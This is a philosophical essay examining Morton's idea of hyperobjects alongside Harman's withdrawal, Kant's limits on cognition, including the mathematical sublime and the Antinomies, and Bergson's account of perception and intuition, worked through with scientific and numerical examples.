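Scientists get around this by discarding most of the numbers. The graph in Morton's book reduces each year to one average temperature. Morton calls mathematical diagrams of this sort a "caricature". The average doesn't show where it rained, but it can still correctly show how much the world has warmed. Edwards argues more generally that an incomplete or simplified picture can be right in some ways, and that it would be strange to call every incomplete picture a misrepresentation.

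The argument from phasing therefore shows that some things, including the climate, are too complex to hold in mind. It gives no reason to think that they cannot be known. How complex they are depends on how many independent quantities somebody wants to track, and that number may be small for a planet's orbit and enormous for a cup of tea.

### The coin, the hammer and the pencil

The third argument is for withdrawal, the claim that every object has a reality that nothing else can fully access. Morton begins with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's example of a coin. However often a person turns the coin over, they never see the other side as the other side, because the side they are looking at is now the near one.

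Heidegger observed that people barely notice a hammer while using it. Their attention is on the nail or the house, and the hammer becomes conspicuous only when it breaks. In *Poisoned Ground*, Morton concludes that the hammer's essence must have been withdrawn before it broke. Harman goes further. He says that studying the hammer doesn't exhaust it any more than using it does, and that the same holds between objects when no person is involved. In a passage that Edwards quotes, Harman writes that raindrops, snowflakes, gusts of wind and crashing helicopters do not meet "the full reality of the mountain". They meet it only in a simplified form.

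Descartes thought that a climber with a hand on the rock was touching the mountain itself. Harman would say that the climber, like the raindrop, has reached only a translation of it. This claim is much more radical than saying that the mountain is too big to embrace. Morton applies it to small things as readily as to large ones, and says that not even a pencil apprehends itself as it really is.

The coin and the hammer don't seem to establish anything so strong. The coin shows that every view leaves something out. It doesn't follow that every view leaves out the same thing, since each side of the coin is hidden from some views and visible from others. A carpenter who stops to look at the hammer can usually notice what they missed while working. Harman is right that looking won't reveal everything about the hammer either, but this shows only that there is always more to find out.

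### Does size make the gap wider?

If pencils withdraw just as climates do, size appears to be irrelevant, as it did with viscosity and the other properties. Morton again answers that size affects what people notice. They overlook the gap between a thing and its appearance in a pencil, but hyperobjects have "magnified this weirdness of things for our inspection" because they "so massively outscale us".

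This would be a good answer if the gap we notice with the climate were the same one. Morton thinks it is at least similar, and compares the difference between weather and climate to Kant's claim that we never perceive a raindrop as it is in itself. But the two gaps differ in an important way. Someone who has felt one wet afternoon can learn more about the climate by collecting thirty years of records, while observing more raindrops would not bring anyone closer to Kant's raindrop in itself. Morton agrees with Harman that we cannot even get closer to a withdrawn object, and compares the attempt to running towards the Moon while forgetting that one is on the surface of the Earth.

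More observation narrows the gap between a sample and the whole, but not the gap that withdrawal describes. Size widens the first gap, at least when the whole varies from place to place, but it can't widen the second, which is supposed to be absolute even for a pencil. A person who is struck by how little of the climate they can see has therefore learned something about sampling, but probably nothing about withdrawal.

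### Describing what is withdrawn

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale raises a more basic objection in his 2014 book on Harman, *Object-Oriented Philosophy: The Noumenon's New Clothes*. "Noumenon" is Kant's term for a thing considered apart from how it appears to us. If nothing has access to an object's reality, it is hard to see how Harman could be entitled to describe that reality, or even to say that it exists. Edwards also thinks that withdrawal is little more than Kant's idea revived.

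Harman defends withdrawal by arguing that it rules out only direct access to things. We can still get at them indirectly, above all through metaphor. His favourite example, taken from an essay by José Ortega y Gasset, is a line by the poet López Picó that likens a cypress to the ghost of a dead flame. Harman thinks the line makes the reader sense a cypress beyond any list of its properties, though without ever presenting one directly.

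Edwards objects that somebody has to read the poem. Harman wanted a theory in which humans have no special place among objects, but his account of metaphor depends on an "I" who brings the cypress and the flame together. It is hard to say what would take the place of that "I" when a raindrop lands on a mountain.

The metaphor also raises a difficulty, because its aptness depends on something readers already know about the shape of the tree. Cypresses are tall, dark and pointed, rather like a flame that has gone out, and the same line about a pumpkin would not work. If indirect access can be better or worse in this way, it gives us some truths about the object, and "withdrawal" means only that our knowledge is incomplete. If it gives us no truths, Harman needs to explain what it is access to.

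Harman would probably reply that even all the truths about a cypress would not add up to a cypress. That is correct, since even a perfect botanical description is not a tree. But this is the same platitude as the one about the brick. Nobody who wants to know about a tree expects that knowledge to be a tree.

Morton, too, seems to rely on partial knowledge in practice. Near the start of the book, Morton argues that some metaphors are better than others because "there are real things for sure," and so rejects the postmodern idea that all metaphors are equally bad. This position is sensible, but it fits better with the caption to the temperature graph than with a reality that nothing can reach.

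### Inside the whale

Morton's last argument is that we have no outside position from which to see the whole. In Percy Shelley's poem *Queen Mab*, a fairy carries the sleeping Ianthe to a place from which she can see all of time. Morton says this journey is impossible. Copernicus taught people that they were not at the centre of the universe, and Morton adds that they cannot get to its edge either. "We are always inside an object," Morton writes, and in *Poisoned Ground* compares our position to Jonah's in the whale. Morton concludes that there is no "metalanguage", meaning a way of talking about things from outside them.

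There are two ideas here, being inside an object and lacking a neutral standpoint, and only the first involves size. A person can be inside the biosphere because it is bigger than they are, but the same is true of a kitchen. Nobody is inside a distant black hole or a stock of plutonium in a vault, so the first idea doesn't apply to everything on Morton's list. The second applies to everything we talk about, because even someone describing a paper cup has a particular body, language and set of interests.

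Being inside a thing does little to stop us from knowing its size or shape. In the third century BC, Eratosthenes worked out the circumference of the Earth without leaving its surface. At noon on midsummer's day the Sun was directly overhead at Syene in southern Egypt, while at Alexandria, about 5,000 stadia to the north, it was a fiftieth of a circle away from the vertical. The Earth's circumference was therefore about 50 × 5,000, or 250,000 stadia. A view from outside would be just as partial, because an astronaut looking back from far away sees only one side of the Earth at a time, as with Husserl's coin.

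Our position matters more when our own behaviour is part of what we are trying to predict. If a forecast of severe warming persuades people to burn less coal, the forecast may be wrong because people believed it. Morton makes a related point in saying that we have no time to learn fully about hyperobjects but have to handle them anyway, and that whatever we do has further effects. People's reactions to a prediction do limit how well we can predict, but this also happens with small things. A rumour about a single small bank can change what happens to the bank if it causes customers to withdraw their money.

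In a review in Electronic Book Review, Robert Seguin thinks Morton gives up on critical distance too quickly. Morton accuses theories descended from Marx, Nietzsche and Freud of leading people to examine the world as though they were not part of it. Seguin calls this a "too-easy evasion", since one of Marx's main aims was to put the thinker back into history. A Marxist can admit to being inside capitalism and still analyse it. Likewise, climate scientists breathe the air and drive to work, but they can still check one instrument against another.

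Seguin also finds it unhelpful to treat humans and rocks as equivalent. This matters for knowledge as well as ethics, because Morton claims in *Poisoned Ground* that chimpanzees and raindrops "appropriate global warming just as much as humans". That may be true if it means only that global warming affects them, but people can sometimes find out that they are wrong about it, which a raindrop cannot do. For example, a person can compare Morton's figure for 30,000 years with Archer's while living inside the atmosphere in question.

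Finally, Seguin accuses Morton of "a kind of quietism", or giving up on action. In the passage he has in mind, Morton considers driving a Prius, criticising people who drive one, installing solar panels and seizing control of the state, and concludes that every position is wrong. But some courses of action do less harm than others, even if none is free of harm. Archer estimates that about a quarter of the carbon dioxide from each tank of petrol will stay in the air long after the rest has gone. A driver who burns half as much petrol will leave roughly half as much of this long-lasting carbon dioxide, and can know this without being able to imagine the year 100,000.

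## Which of Kant's limits on cognition depend on size?

Kant thought that human cognition is limited in three ways. First, people know things only as they appear to human beings. Morton takes the example of the raindrop from Kant, and nobody perceives it as it is in itself. Second, the imagination can hold only so much at once, which Kant illustrates with pyramids and the Milky Way. Third, nobody ever experiences the universe as a whole. Discussions of hyperobjects tend not to distinguish these limits, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

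### The rainbow and the rain

The raindrop example comes from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant uses "intuition" for the immediate representation of a particular thing, and holds that humans have it only through their senses. Everything we sense appears in time, and everything we sense outside us also appears in space. Kant thinks space and time belong to our way of sensing, not to things apart from it. He calls a thing as we experience it under these conditions an "appearance", and the same thing apart from them a "thing in itself". He says we know nothing about what things in themselves are like.

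Kant illustrates this with a sunny shower. He accepts that, in physics, we can call the rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the thing in itself. Two people standing a few metres apart see light from different drops, so each sees a slightly different rainbow, but the same rain makes both of them wet. He then argues that the rain is also only an appearance, and that the drops, their round shape and even the space they fall through belong to our way of sensing.

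Morton uses the raindrop as a model for climate, but the rainbow would be a better model for weather, since both the rainbow and the weather a person meets depend on where that person is. Even thirty years of weather records are records of appearances. Physicists have since discovered that larger raindrops flatten underneath as they fall, so Kant was slightly wrong about their shape. This improves our knowledge of raindrops as they appear, but Kant says that even the clearest possible intuition would bring us no nearer to things in themselves.

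Kant denies that magnifying an appearance, by any amount, would reveal the thing itself. He accuses Leibniz of treating the senses as a confused version of the intellect. On that view, a more powerful mind could get from the appearance to the thing itself by clearing up the confusion, as a magnifying glass can reveal the blue and yellow grains in Leibniz's example of a powder that looks green.

This limit therefore does not depend on size. A raindrop is as unknown in itself as a planet. A creature that lived for a million years would face the same limit if it also sensed things in space and time, as Kant thinks all finite thinking beings may do.

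Kant argues from geometry that space belongs to our way of perceiving and not to things in themselves, and this argument does not depend on size. He says we are certain that two straight lines cannot enclose a space, without needing to check every pair of lines. He thinks nobody could explain this certainty if space belonged to things in themselves. Modern physics has made the argument harder to accept. Light rays are the nearest thing in nature to straight lines, yet light from a distant quasar can pass on both sides of a galaxy and reach the same telescope, because the galaxy's gravity bends its path. A defender of Kant might reply that he was describing how we have to perceive space, not how light behaves.

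### Iron filings

Kant insists that an appearance is not an illusion. Early astronomers thought Saturn had two handles, and he counts this as an illusion because the planet never had them. Better telescopes showed that the "handles" were parts of a ring. The ring is an appearance in Kant's sense, but it is really there for anyone with a good enough telescope, and astronomers can measure it.

Kant also allows knowledge of things that no one has sensed. He says that when iron filings move towards a magnet, we know that a magnetic matter pervades all bodies, although our organs are too coarse to perceive it. We would perceive it if our senses were finer, and their coarseness does not determine what can be an object of experience. Later in the same part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he writes that anything connected to perception by empirical laws is "actual, even although it is not immediately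 perceived".

Physicists now explain the filings by a magnetic field instead of a magnetic matter. Kant was right that the filings were evidence of something unseen, but wrong about what it was. Anyone who infers a cause from its effects runs this risk, whether the cause is too small or too big to see.

Climate seems to pass Kant's test easily. People read thermometers, measure glaciers and use physical laws to connect the results with places where nobody was watching. Kant treats the distant past in the same way, since he takes the claim that something happened long before anyone was born to mean that a chain of experience could in principle lead back to it from what we perceive now. He also allows us to infer effects from causes, so he would not object in principle to calculating how much of the carbon dioxide from today's coal will still be in the air in 100,000 years.

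Finer senses would have revealed the magnetic matter if it had existed, but even with the finest senses we would have to calculate the averages that make up a climate. Kant can allow for this because he thinks all knowledge of nature requires us to think about what the senses supply as well as receive it. So for Kant climate is an ordinary subject of knowledge, though it is a pattern in what happens to the air and the oceans, not a further thing behind them.

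### Too near the pyramid

In a later book, *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant describes a limit that does depend on size. He distinguishes measuring something in numbers from judging its size by eye. Numbers never run out, but every measurement needs a unit. We can give the length of that unit in some other unit, but eventually somebody has to look at a foot rule and see how long a foot is.

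Kant says the imagination has to do two things to take in a size by eye. It has to apprehend the parts one after another, which it can do without end. It also has to comprehend them, or hold them together as one whole, which gets harder with each new part. Comprehension reaches its maximum when the earliest parts begin to fade as new ones arrive, so that the imagination loses as much as it gains.

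Kant takes an example from Nicolas Savary, a French traveller who advised visitors to the pyramids not to stand too close or too far away. From far away, the tiers of stone are indistinct. Up close, the eye needs time to travel from the base to the top (about 139 metres and about 200 tiers on the Great Pyramid), and the lowest tiers have partly faded from the imagination before it gets there. Kant thinks the same process may explain the bewilderment visitors are said to feel on first entering St Peter's in Rome.

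The advice is puzzling because Kant thinks the failure of comprehension moves us, and this failure seems worst close up. Merritt (2018), in *The Sublime*, suggests that the visitor has to find a "sweet spot" where they try to see the whole pyramid and only just fail. Someone standing right against the stone would not be trying to see the whole.

This limit depends on size relative to the viewer. A one-hundredth scale model of St Peter's would have the same pillars and arches, but its interior would be less than two metres long, and anyone could take it in at a glance. The model has as many parts as the church, so the number of parts can't be the whole explanation here.

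But shrinking a thing does not always help, because we also lose detail. On a globe one metre across, the smallest mark that most people can see is about a tenth of a millimetre wide, which represents more than a kilometre of the Earth's surface. Mount Everest would be 0.7 millimetres high. We can take in the outline of the Earth or the houses in a street, but not the outline and every house at once. How hard a thing is to comprehend therefore depends on its size relative to the smallest part we want to keep in view.

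Kant thinks this maximum limits what we can picture or hold in mind as a whole, but not what we can measure or calculate. He says that the imagination cannot comprehend the Earth's diameter in one intuition, but that we can comprehend it as a number (about 42 million, in feet). He adds that arithmetic gets just as far whether we count in tens or in fours.

### From a person to the Milky Way

Kant also describes how we can work up to something enormous by using each thing to measure the next. We compare a tree with a person, a mountain with the tree, the Earth with the mountain, the planetary system with the Earth, and the Milky Way with the planetary system. He suggests a mountain a mile high but gives no other figures. Modern figures follow, using Neptune's orbit, which was unknown in 1790, as the edge of the planetary system.

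| Thing measured | Approximate size | Times the size of the thing before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1.8 metres | – |
| Tree | 18 metres | 10 |
| Mountain | 1.6 kilometres | 89 |
| Earth | 12,700 kilometres | 7,900 |
| Planetary system | 9 billion kilometres | 710,000 |
| Milky Way | 100,000 light years | 105 million |

Multiplying the ratios together shows that it would take about 5 × 10²⁰ people lying head to foot to cross the Milky Way. Anyone can picture a tree ten times as tall as a person, and perhaps a mountain as tall as 89 trees, but nobody can picture 710,000 Earths in a row. With modern figures, then, we can understand every ratio in Kant's chain as a number but picture only the smallest ones.

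We can repair the chain by adding more steps. If each thing is ten times the size of the one before, 21 steps are enough to get from a person to something larger than the Milky Way, and no step is harder to picture than a row of ten coins beside a single coin. Charles and Ray Eames's 1977 film *Powers of Ten* does this, starting with a picnic in Chicago and showing a view ten times wider every ten seconds. The viewer can follow each step, but the picnic disappears long before the galaxy fills the screen. Even a much sharper screen would not bring it back, because in a picture of the Milky Way one metre wide, even Neptune's orbit would be only about ten nanometres across, smaller than almost any virus.

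The same method works for time. An 80-year life fits into 5,000 years of written history 62.5 times, and written history fits into Morton's 100,000 years 20 times. We can grasp each of these comparisons, and multiplying them gives 1,250 lifetimes, but this does not enable us to hold all of those lives in mind.

### Is Kant's sublime about infinity?

Kant thinks a failure of comprehension can produce a feeling he calls the mathematical sublime. We feel displeasure because the imagination can't present the whole, then pleasure because we discover we can still think of a whole beyond anything our senses could present.

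In *Hyperobjects*, Morton associates this feeling with infinity, which he says reminds us of our own cognitive powers. He describes the mathematical sublime as the realisation that infinity is a magnitude beyond all magnitudes. Hyperobjects supposedly differ because they confront us with a magnitude that is very large but finite.

But the pyramids and St Peter's are finite. The imagination fails with these buildings at a size of one or two hundred metres, and it would fail in the same way for a visitor who had never heard of infinity. Kant excludes buildings from the purest examples of the sublime because their builders' purposes determine their form and size, so Morton could object to these examples. But the mountains and stormy oceans Kant prefers are also finite, as are the Earth and the Milky Way in his chain of measures.

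Some passages also support Morton. Kant writes that nature is sublime in those appearances that "convey the idea of their infinity", and that the infinite is absolutely great, whereas everything in nature is great only by comparison. Merritt gives the example of the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful bomb ever exploded, whose power we could still express as a number of horses. A telescope can make anything look small by showing us something bigger. When we look for a measure so big that nothing could make it look small, we come to think of nature as an absolute whole.

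To explain how a finite mountain can lead someone to the thought of infinity, Merritt points to Edmund Burke's 1757 account of the sublime. When we see the same thing repeated many times, as in the rows of crosses in a military cemetery, we stop noticing any end to it, and the imagination carries on. Giesbers (2026), in *Kant's Sublime in Context*, thinks Burke anticipated Kant here, because for both of them something that seems to have no limits affects us as though it were infinite.

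Howard (2025), in *Kant on the Philosophical Significance of the Telescope*, argues that the infinity in question is only potential. In Kant's chain of measures, we keep arriving at larger units and see no reason to stop, but we never have an infinitely large thing before us. Gadris, in *Striving*, is closer to Morton, describing the imagination as trying and failing to comprehend the absolute in a single intuition. Howard's account fits the chain of measures better, since every unit in it is finite, but Gadris's better fits Kant's remark that reason requires us to think even of infinite past time as a complete whole.

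Morton is right about the idea that the sublime leads to, but overlooks the failure that comes first, which Kant had already described: we confront something finite that is too big to take in. The two differ more in what they make of this experience. Morton thinks it should humble us, whereas Kant thinks it reminds us that we are more than creatures of sense.

Scholars disagree about how to interpret that reminder. On the standard reading, according to Merritt, sheer size appeals to our theoretical reason, while overwhelming power, as in a hurricane, appeals to our practical or moral reason. Merritt argues that both depend on a commitment to morality, because Kant has already warned that it is a mistake to seek theoretical knowledge of an absolute whole, and a reminder of that temptation should give no pleasure. Gadris wants to keep the sublime distinct from moral respect, as a route from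 nature to freedom that is neither theoretical nor practical. Merritt seems clearly right that, for Kant, calling something sublime expresses a feeling and adds nothing to our knowledge of the object, so a visitor overwhelmed by the Great Pyramid has not discovered that its height is unknowable.

### The world as a whole

Kant's third limit concerns the world as a whole, meaning everything that exists in space and time. In the Antinomies, a section of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he presents pairs of arguments that seem to prove opposite conclusions. The first pair is about whether the world has a beginning in time and an edge in space.

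If the world had no beginning, an infinite series of events must have finished by now, but according to Kant's argument, nobody could complete an infinite series one step at a time. If the world did begin, there was empty time before it, and nothing in empty time could explain why the world began at one moment and not another. The arguments about space are similar. An infinite world would take forever to go through part by part, while a finite one would have an edge with only empty space outside, which nobody could perceive.

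Kant rejects both conclusions because both assume that the world exists as a complete whole of appearances. He compares the choice between them to the claim that every body smells either good or bad, which overlooks bodies that don't smell at all. In experience we always find some particular event or region, and can then look for an earlier cause or a larger region. Kant therefore says that reason sets us the complete series as a task, but that the series is never given. In *Critique of Pure Reason*, he adds that ideas like that of a complete series are not arbitrary, because we come to them naturally when we keep asking for the cause of each cause.

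Kant's arguments now look weak. A series can have a last member without a first, as the negative whole numbers do when listed in increasing order up to −1. Einstein's theory of gravity also allows space to be finite without having an edge, like the surface of a ball, so a finite world would not need empty space outside it. But Kant's positive point does not depend on every detail of his arguments. Even if cosmologists conclude that space is finite, they will infer this from the part they can observe, without being presented with the whole.

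Kant's limit on our knowledge of the world as a whole doesn't depend on the world's size, because he raises the same problem about dividing small things. We can ask whether a pebble consists of parts that have no parts of their own, and he thinks experience can never give us a complete division of it. Howard quotes Kant's definition of the world as the totality of appearances "in the great as well as in the small". Kant's argument about the edge of the world would also be the same if the edge were only as far away as the next village, because we still could not perceive the emptiness beyond it.

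The Antinomies concern the world as a whole, so they don't make it impossible to survey most hyperobjects, such as the biosphere. The Earth's atmosphere is enormous, but it is only one part of the world. Satellites orbit above most of it, and weather stations sample it from below. No one can trace every cause of its present state back to the beginning of time, but the same is true of a puddle, so that difficulty doesn't come from the atmosphere's size.

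### The telescope and the abyss

Howard asks what astronomy taught Kant about the limits of knowledge. In a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant says that astronomers' most important achievement has been to reveal "the abyss of ignorance", a phrase Locke had used before him. This seems odd at first, because telescopes make us less ignorant. The Milky Way looks like a whitish streak to the naked eye, but through a telescope it is a multitude of stars. Kant points out that some ancient thinkers had inferred this long before anyone could see it.

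Howard's solution is that knowledge and awareness of ignorance grow together. An astronomer who has counted the stars in one part of the sky has a much better idea of how many remain than someone who has only seen the streak. Howard also points to Kant's distinction between limits and boundaries. New discoveries can always push back the limits of the natural sciences, but the boundary between what we can know and what we can only think is fixed, and the complete physical universe lies beyond it.

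This explains well why telescopes might have set Kant thinking about the boundary, but telescopes can't establish where it is. A sailor who keeps finding new islands learns that there are more than anyone thought, but this doesn't show that finding them all is impossible. To show that we could never know the whole, Kant needs something like the argument of the Antinomies, which he could have made without a telescope.

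Merritt and Howard also describe the whole differently. Merritt says that appearances are infinite and form a whole we have no cognitive access to. Howard says that our knowledge of the universe progresses indefinitely without reaching a totality. Howard's wording is closer to Kant's solution of the first Antinomy, in which the world of appearances is neither a finite whole nor an infinite one. Both agree that we need the idea of the whole in some form, even though we can't have the knowledge it seems to make possible.

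### Missing carbon

In an appendix to his discussion of the Antinomies and related errors, Kant calls an idea of a complete whole "regulative", which means that it guides our inquiries without describing an object we could find. He compares it to the point behind a mirror from which the reflected light seems to come. There is nothing there, but we can use the mirror to see what is behind us. Similarly, when we think of all our knowledge as parts of a single system, we notice connections we would otherwise have missed.

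Kant's main example is chemistry. Chemists had reduced all salts to two main kinds, acids and alkalis, and suspected that even these were varieties of one basic material. They had reduced the different "earths", the materials of stones and metals, to three and then to two, and were still looking for a single one behind them. Kant says scientists also need to look for differences, or nobody would have discovered that absorbent earths come in several kinds. Chemists never found a single earth, and they now recognise more than a hundred elements, but the search encouraged them to keep comparing substances.

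Climate science has a more successful example. In the 1980s, people were adding roughly 7.0 billion tonnes of carbon to the air each year by burning fuel and clearing forests. About 3.4 billion tonnes stayed in the air and about 2.0 billion went into the ocean, which left 1.6 billion unaccounted for. Researchers called this the "missing sink" and eventually concluded that forests and other plants on land were taking up most of it. Nobody had observed the whole carbon cycle, but researchers could infer from the idea of a complete account, in which every tonne goes somewhere, that they had overlooked something and roughly how much.

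The researchers could be confident that the account had to balance because carbon atoms don't vanish, which is a law of nature and not just a guide to research. Their assumption that all the flows would fit into one intelligible system was more speculative. Kant seems unsure how much we may assume here. He first says that the unity of our knowledge is only "projected", a problem for us to work on. A few pages later, he says we have to presuppose that nature really is systematic, because otherwise we would have no reason to look for the unity. Commentators still disagree about how to reconcile these statements. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a researcher who merely hopes there is a system will look in the same places as one who is sure of it.

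### From the parts to the whole

Kant describes a further limit in section 77 of the *Critique of Judgement* (translated by J. H. Bernard). He says that we understand things through general concepts and explain a whole in nature as the result of its parts acting on one another. He contrasts this with a possible understanding that would start with an intuition of the whole and see from it how the parts had to be. He does not claim that such an understanding exists, only that ours may not be the only possible kind.

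The difference matters most with living things. We can explain a heap of sand by saying how each grain got there. But the leaves of a tree feed the trunk and roots, which in turn keep the leaves alive, so each part seems to be there because of the whole. Kant says that since we can't start from the whole, we start from the idea of it and think of the tree as if someone had designed it. He thinks this can guide our study of trees but doesn't show that anyone designed them.

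The biosphere contains many loops of this kind, but Kant's restriction applies to any whole whose parts depend on one another in this way, whatever its size. A mind with a memory good enough to hold every organism on Earth in view would still have to piece the biosphere together from its parts if it thought as we do. Kant doubted that there would ever be a Newton who could explain how even a blade of grass is produced by working from its parts. Darwin later showed how natural selection could produce organisms that look designed, and biologists now explain much more of a plant by its parts and its history than Kant thought possible.

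## Why did Bergson think the intellect misses moving realities?

Kant thought that people could never know what lies behind appearances. About a century later, Henri Bergson agreed that we usually know things only from the outside, but he thought this was a habit we could break with enough effort. One of his favourite examples of what we miss is the raising of an arm. In *An Introduction to Metaphysics*, Bergson (1903) says that someone who raises an arm has a simple perception of the movement from within. An observer sees the arm pass through a series of points and could go on counting more points between them for ever. In *Creative Evolution*, Bergson (1911; first published in French in 1907) finds the same difficulty in the whole history of life, which is vastly larger than an arm but is also moving.

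### What the body leaves out

Bergson's account of perception in *Matter and Memory* (1896) starts from the idea that every part of the material world acts on every other part. The human body is one of these parts, so many things act on it without anyone noticing. The Moon pulls on a 70-kilogram person with a force equal to the weight of about a quarter of a gram, and radio waves pass through the person all day, but the person perceives neither.

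Bergson thought philosophers should have asked why we perceive so little of what is already there. They had usually asked how the brain produces a picture of the world from the signals that reach it. A stone automatically passes on whatever acts on it, but a living body can hesitate between several responses, and it picks out only the influences that bear on what it might do. Perceiving is therefore a kind of subtraction, which Bergson compares to light reflecting off a surface because it strikes at too shallow an angle to pass through. The reflection adds nothing to the light, but it shows the outline of the thing the light came from.

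How far an animal perceives depends on how long it can delay its response. A very simple organism has to react at once, so it needs little more than touch. An animal that can wait benefits from sight and hearing, which let it detect food and danger further away.

Oddly, this theory implies that an unconscious speck of matter takes in more than a person does, since it receives and passes on influences from the entire universe. Morton similarly claims that raindrops appropriate global warming just as much as humans do. But Bergson doesn't think the speck is better informed than we are. He says that consciousness consists in choosing among these influences, which he calls "discernment". Perceiving only part of what is there is not simply a defect. A barometer, for example, is useful because it responds to air pressure and hardly anything else. If it responded just as strongly to heat and passing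 lorries, nobody could learn anything from it.

Bergson admits that this first account is too simple. Our perceptions are full of memories, which often crowd out what the senses supply. Even the briefest perception takes time, and a great deal can happen in that time.

### Twenty-five thousand years of red light

In the last chapter of *Matter and Memory*, Bergson works out how much happens while someone looks at a red light for one second. Red light vibrates about 400 trillion times a second. (The English translation has "400 billions", in the old British sense of a billion as a million million.) Bergson takes from the physiologist Sigmund Exner the figure of 1/500 of a second, or 0.002 seconds, for the shortest gap that people can notice. Suppose that someone could experience the vibrations one by one, with this gap between them. It would take them

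4 × 10¹⁴ × 0.002 = 8 × 10¹¹ seconds.

A year is about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to some 25,000 years, or about five times the length of written history.

Bergson concludes that perception condenses many changes into one impression, so that red is how an enormous number of changes appears to a being that cannot separate them. If we could live through the same second more slowly, he suggests, the colour would grow paler and lengthen into a series of impressions. Something like this happens with deep notes. The lowest note on a piano vibrates 27.5 times a second, slowly enough that a listener can almost hear the separate beats.

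He also concludes that there is no single rhythm of "duration", his name for time as it flows, with each moment carrying the past into the next. A person may sleep for a few minutes and have a dream that spans days or weeks. A consciousness that condensed events much more than ours does might watch the whole of human history in a very short time and see only its main phases.

A being that condensed our time as drastically as Bergson says we condense red light would fit 25,000 of our years into one of its seconds. Morton's 100,000 years would last about four seconds for it, and it could easily follow the slow decline of the carbon dioxide from beginning to end. But it would no more notice a storm or a summer than we notice a single vibration of light. It might experience global warming as one changing quality, like a fading colour. A being with the right timescale for a hyperobject might therefore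 still not hold it in mind, because it would not notice the parts.

The calculation shows that light vibrates much faster than we can notice, but not that memory gathers the vibrations together. Physiologists now explain colour vision by pigments in the eye that absorb some wavelengths more readily than others. The eye never registers the vibrations one at a time, so memory has no separate vibrations to merge.

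Some animals divide time more finely than others, as Bergson supposed. Most people see a lamp as steady if it flashes more than about 60 times a second, while some flies can follow more than 200 flashes. *Creative Evolution* adds that the greater an animal's power of acting, the more changes it probably condenses into one instant. Peregrine falcons seem to contradict this. They catch other birds in mid-air and can follow flicker about twice as fast as people can, since a fast hunter would need to separate more moments instead of merging them. Bergson could reply that by power of acting he meant freedom to choose, not speed.

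### The regiment on the screen

Bergson extends the argument from perception to the intellect, which he thinks evolved to help living bodies act on the things around them. Solids are the easiest things to act on because they keep their shape, as a stone does when someone uses it as a hammer. He thinks we modeled our concepts on solids, which is why the intellect does so well in geometry.

Acting also makes people attend to results. Someone who lifts an arm thinks of where it will end up, not of each muscle contracting. *Creative Evolution* finds the same bias in language. Adjectives and nouns stand for states, and even a verb mostly calls up the plan or outcome of an action. A flower turning into a fruit and a larva turning into an insect are very different changes, but we think of each as a series of states and add the same vague idea of "becoming" to both.

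Bergson compares our ordinary knowledge to the cinema. To show a regiment marching past on a screen, someone could cut out a jointed figure for every soldier and make each one march in its own way, but this would take a huge amount of work and look stiff. A film-maker instead shows a series of still photographs in quick succession. The movement comes from the projector, and it is the same whether the film shows a regiment or a flower. In his view, we likewise take snapshots of a changing reality and string them together on a general idea of change. If we then try to catch what happened between two snapshots, we only get a third snapshot.

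Bergson has no objection to the intellect's snapshots in everyday life. A cook needs to know whether the potatoes are done, not what softening is in itself. He objects when philosophers mistake the snapshots for reality, as he thinks Zeno of Elea did in the fifth century BC. Zeno argued that a flying arrow never moves, because at each moment it is in one place and therefore at rest. Bergson replies that the arrow is never *in* any place along its path. It could have stopped at one, but then there would have been two flights with a rest between them. The flight can't be divided, although we can divide the line the arrow travelled as often as we like.

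Bergson treats Zeno's story of Achilles and the tortoise in the same way. Suppose Achilles runs at 10 metres a second and the tortoise at 1 metre a second, with a start of 9 metres. By the time Achilles has covered the 9 metres, the tortoise is 0.9 metres ahead; when he has covered those, it is 0.09 metres ahead, and so on without end. Bergson replies that Achilles runs in strides, not in these stages, and that a few strides take him past the tortoise. A mathematician would accept Zeno's stages and add them up to get 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 + … = 10 metres, which Achilles covers in exactly one second. Both answers get Achilles past the tortoise, but only Bergson's implies that something is wrong with dividing up a movement.

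### Photographs of a town

Bergson had already argued in the 1903 essay that outside views never add up to the thing itself. Photographs of a town from every possible position would not be equivalent to "the solid town in which we walk about". A visitor who sketches Paris can write "Paris" under each sketch and fit them together later because they have been there, but someone who has never been there could not get the same impression from any number of accurate sketches.

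Bergson's reason is that the sketches are not parts of Paris. A tower of Notre-Dame is a part, but a drawing of the tower records it from one side and leaves out the stones. He makes the same point about a poem. Someone who knows the poem can put its jumbled letters back in order, but someone who doesn't cannot recover its meaning from the letters, because they are not pieces of the meaning.

This distinction between parts and views is useful for thinking about hyperobjects. A town's average July temperature is a view of its climate, made for a purpose by leaving out almost everything that happened in thirty Julys. A bar of plutonium, by contrast, is a part of all the plutonium on Earth. Graphs of the climate are views too, so no number of them will add up to the climate.

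Still, the example of the town proves less than Bergson wants. Photographs are obviously not a town, but surveyors can combine overlapping photographs into an accurate three-dimensional model and use it to measure a tower without climbing it. A stranger who had studied the model might find their way around better than some of the residents, but would lack familiarity with how the place looks, sounds and feels.

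Even the visitor to Paris must have built up a sense of the whole from partial views. Paris covers about 105 square kilometres, and people get to know it street by street, much as Kant's traveller takes in the pyramid tier by tier. Nobody can visit the global climate, so it is unclear what could play the role that having been to Paris plays for the sketches.

### Intuition takes work

Bergson's remedy is "intuition", an effort to grasp a moving reality from within. Kant uses the word differently, for what the senses present to us. Bergson thinks everyone grasps at least their own self from within, as it continues through time. Even when someone looks at a motionless object, the experience keeps changing, if only because each moment includes a memory of the one before. *Creative Evolution* compares this accumulation of memory to a snowball that grows as it rolls.

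In the essay, Bergson tries several other images and explains what is wrong with each. He compares the past to thread winding onto a ball behind us, but one stretch of thread is like another, while no two moments of a conscious life are the same. A spectrum has the right variety, but its colours lie side by side, and elastic being stretched has the right continuity but no variety. He deliberately uses many images so that readers won't mistake any one of them for the experience and will have to make the effort to grasp it themselves.

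Unlike a hunch, intuition in this sense takes preparation and effort, which Bergson compares to writing. An author who has studied a subject for a long time and made all the notes still needs a further, often painful, effort to get to the heart of it before the material fits together. A philosopher likewise needs a mass of facts so large that the preconceptions of the people who gathered them cancel out. The resulting concepts should fit one thing closely, unlike ready-made clothes, which suit Peter as well as Paul because they show the shape of neither.

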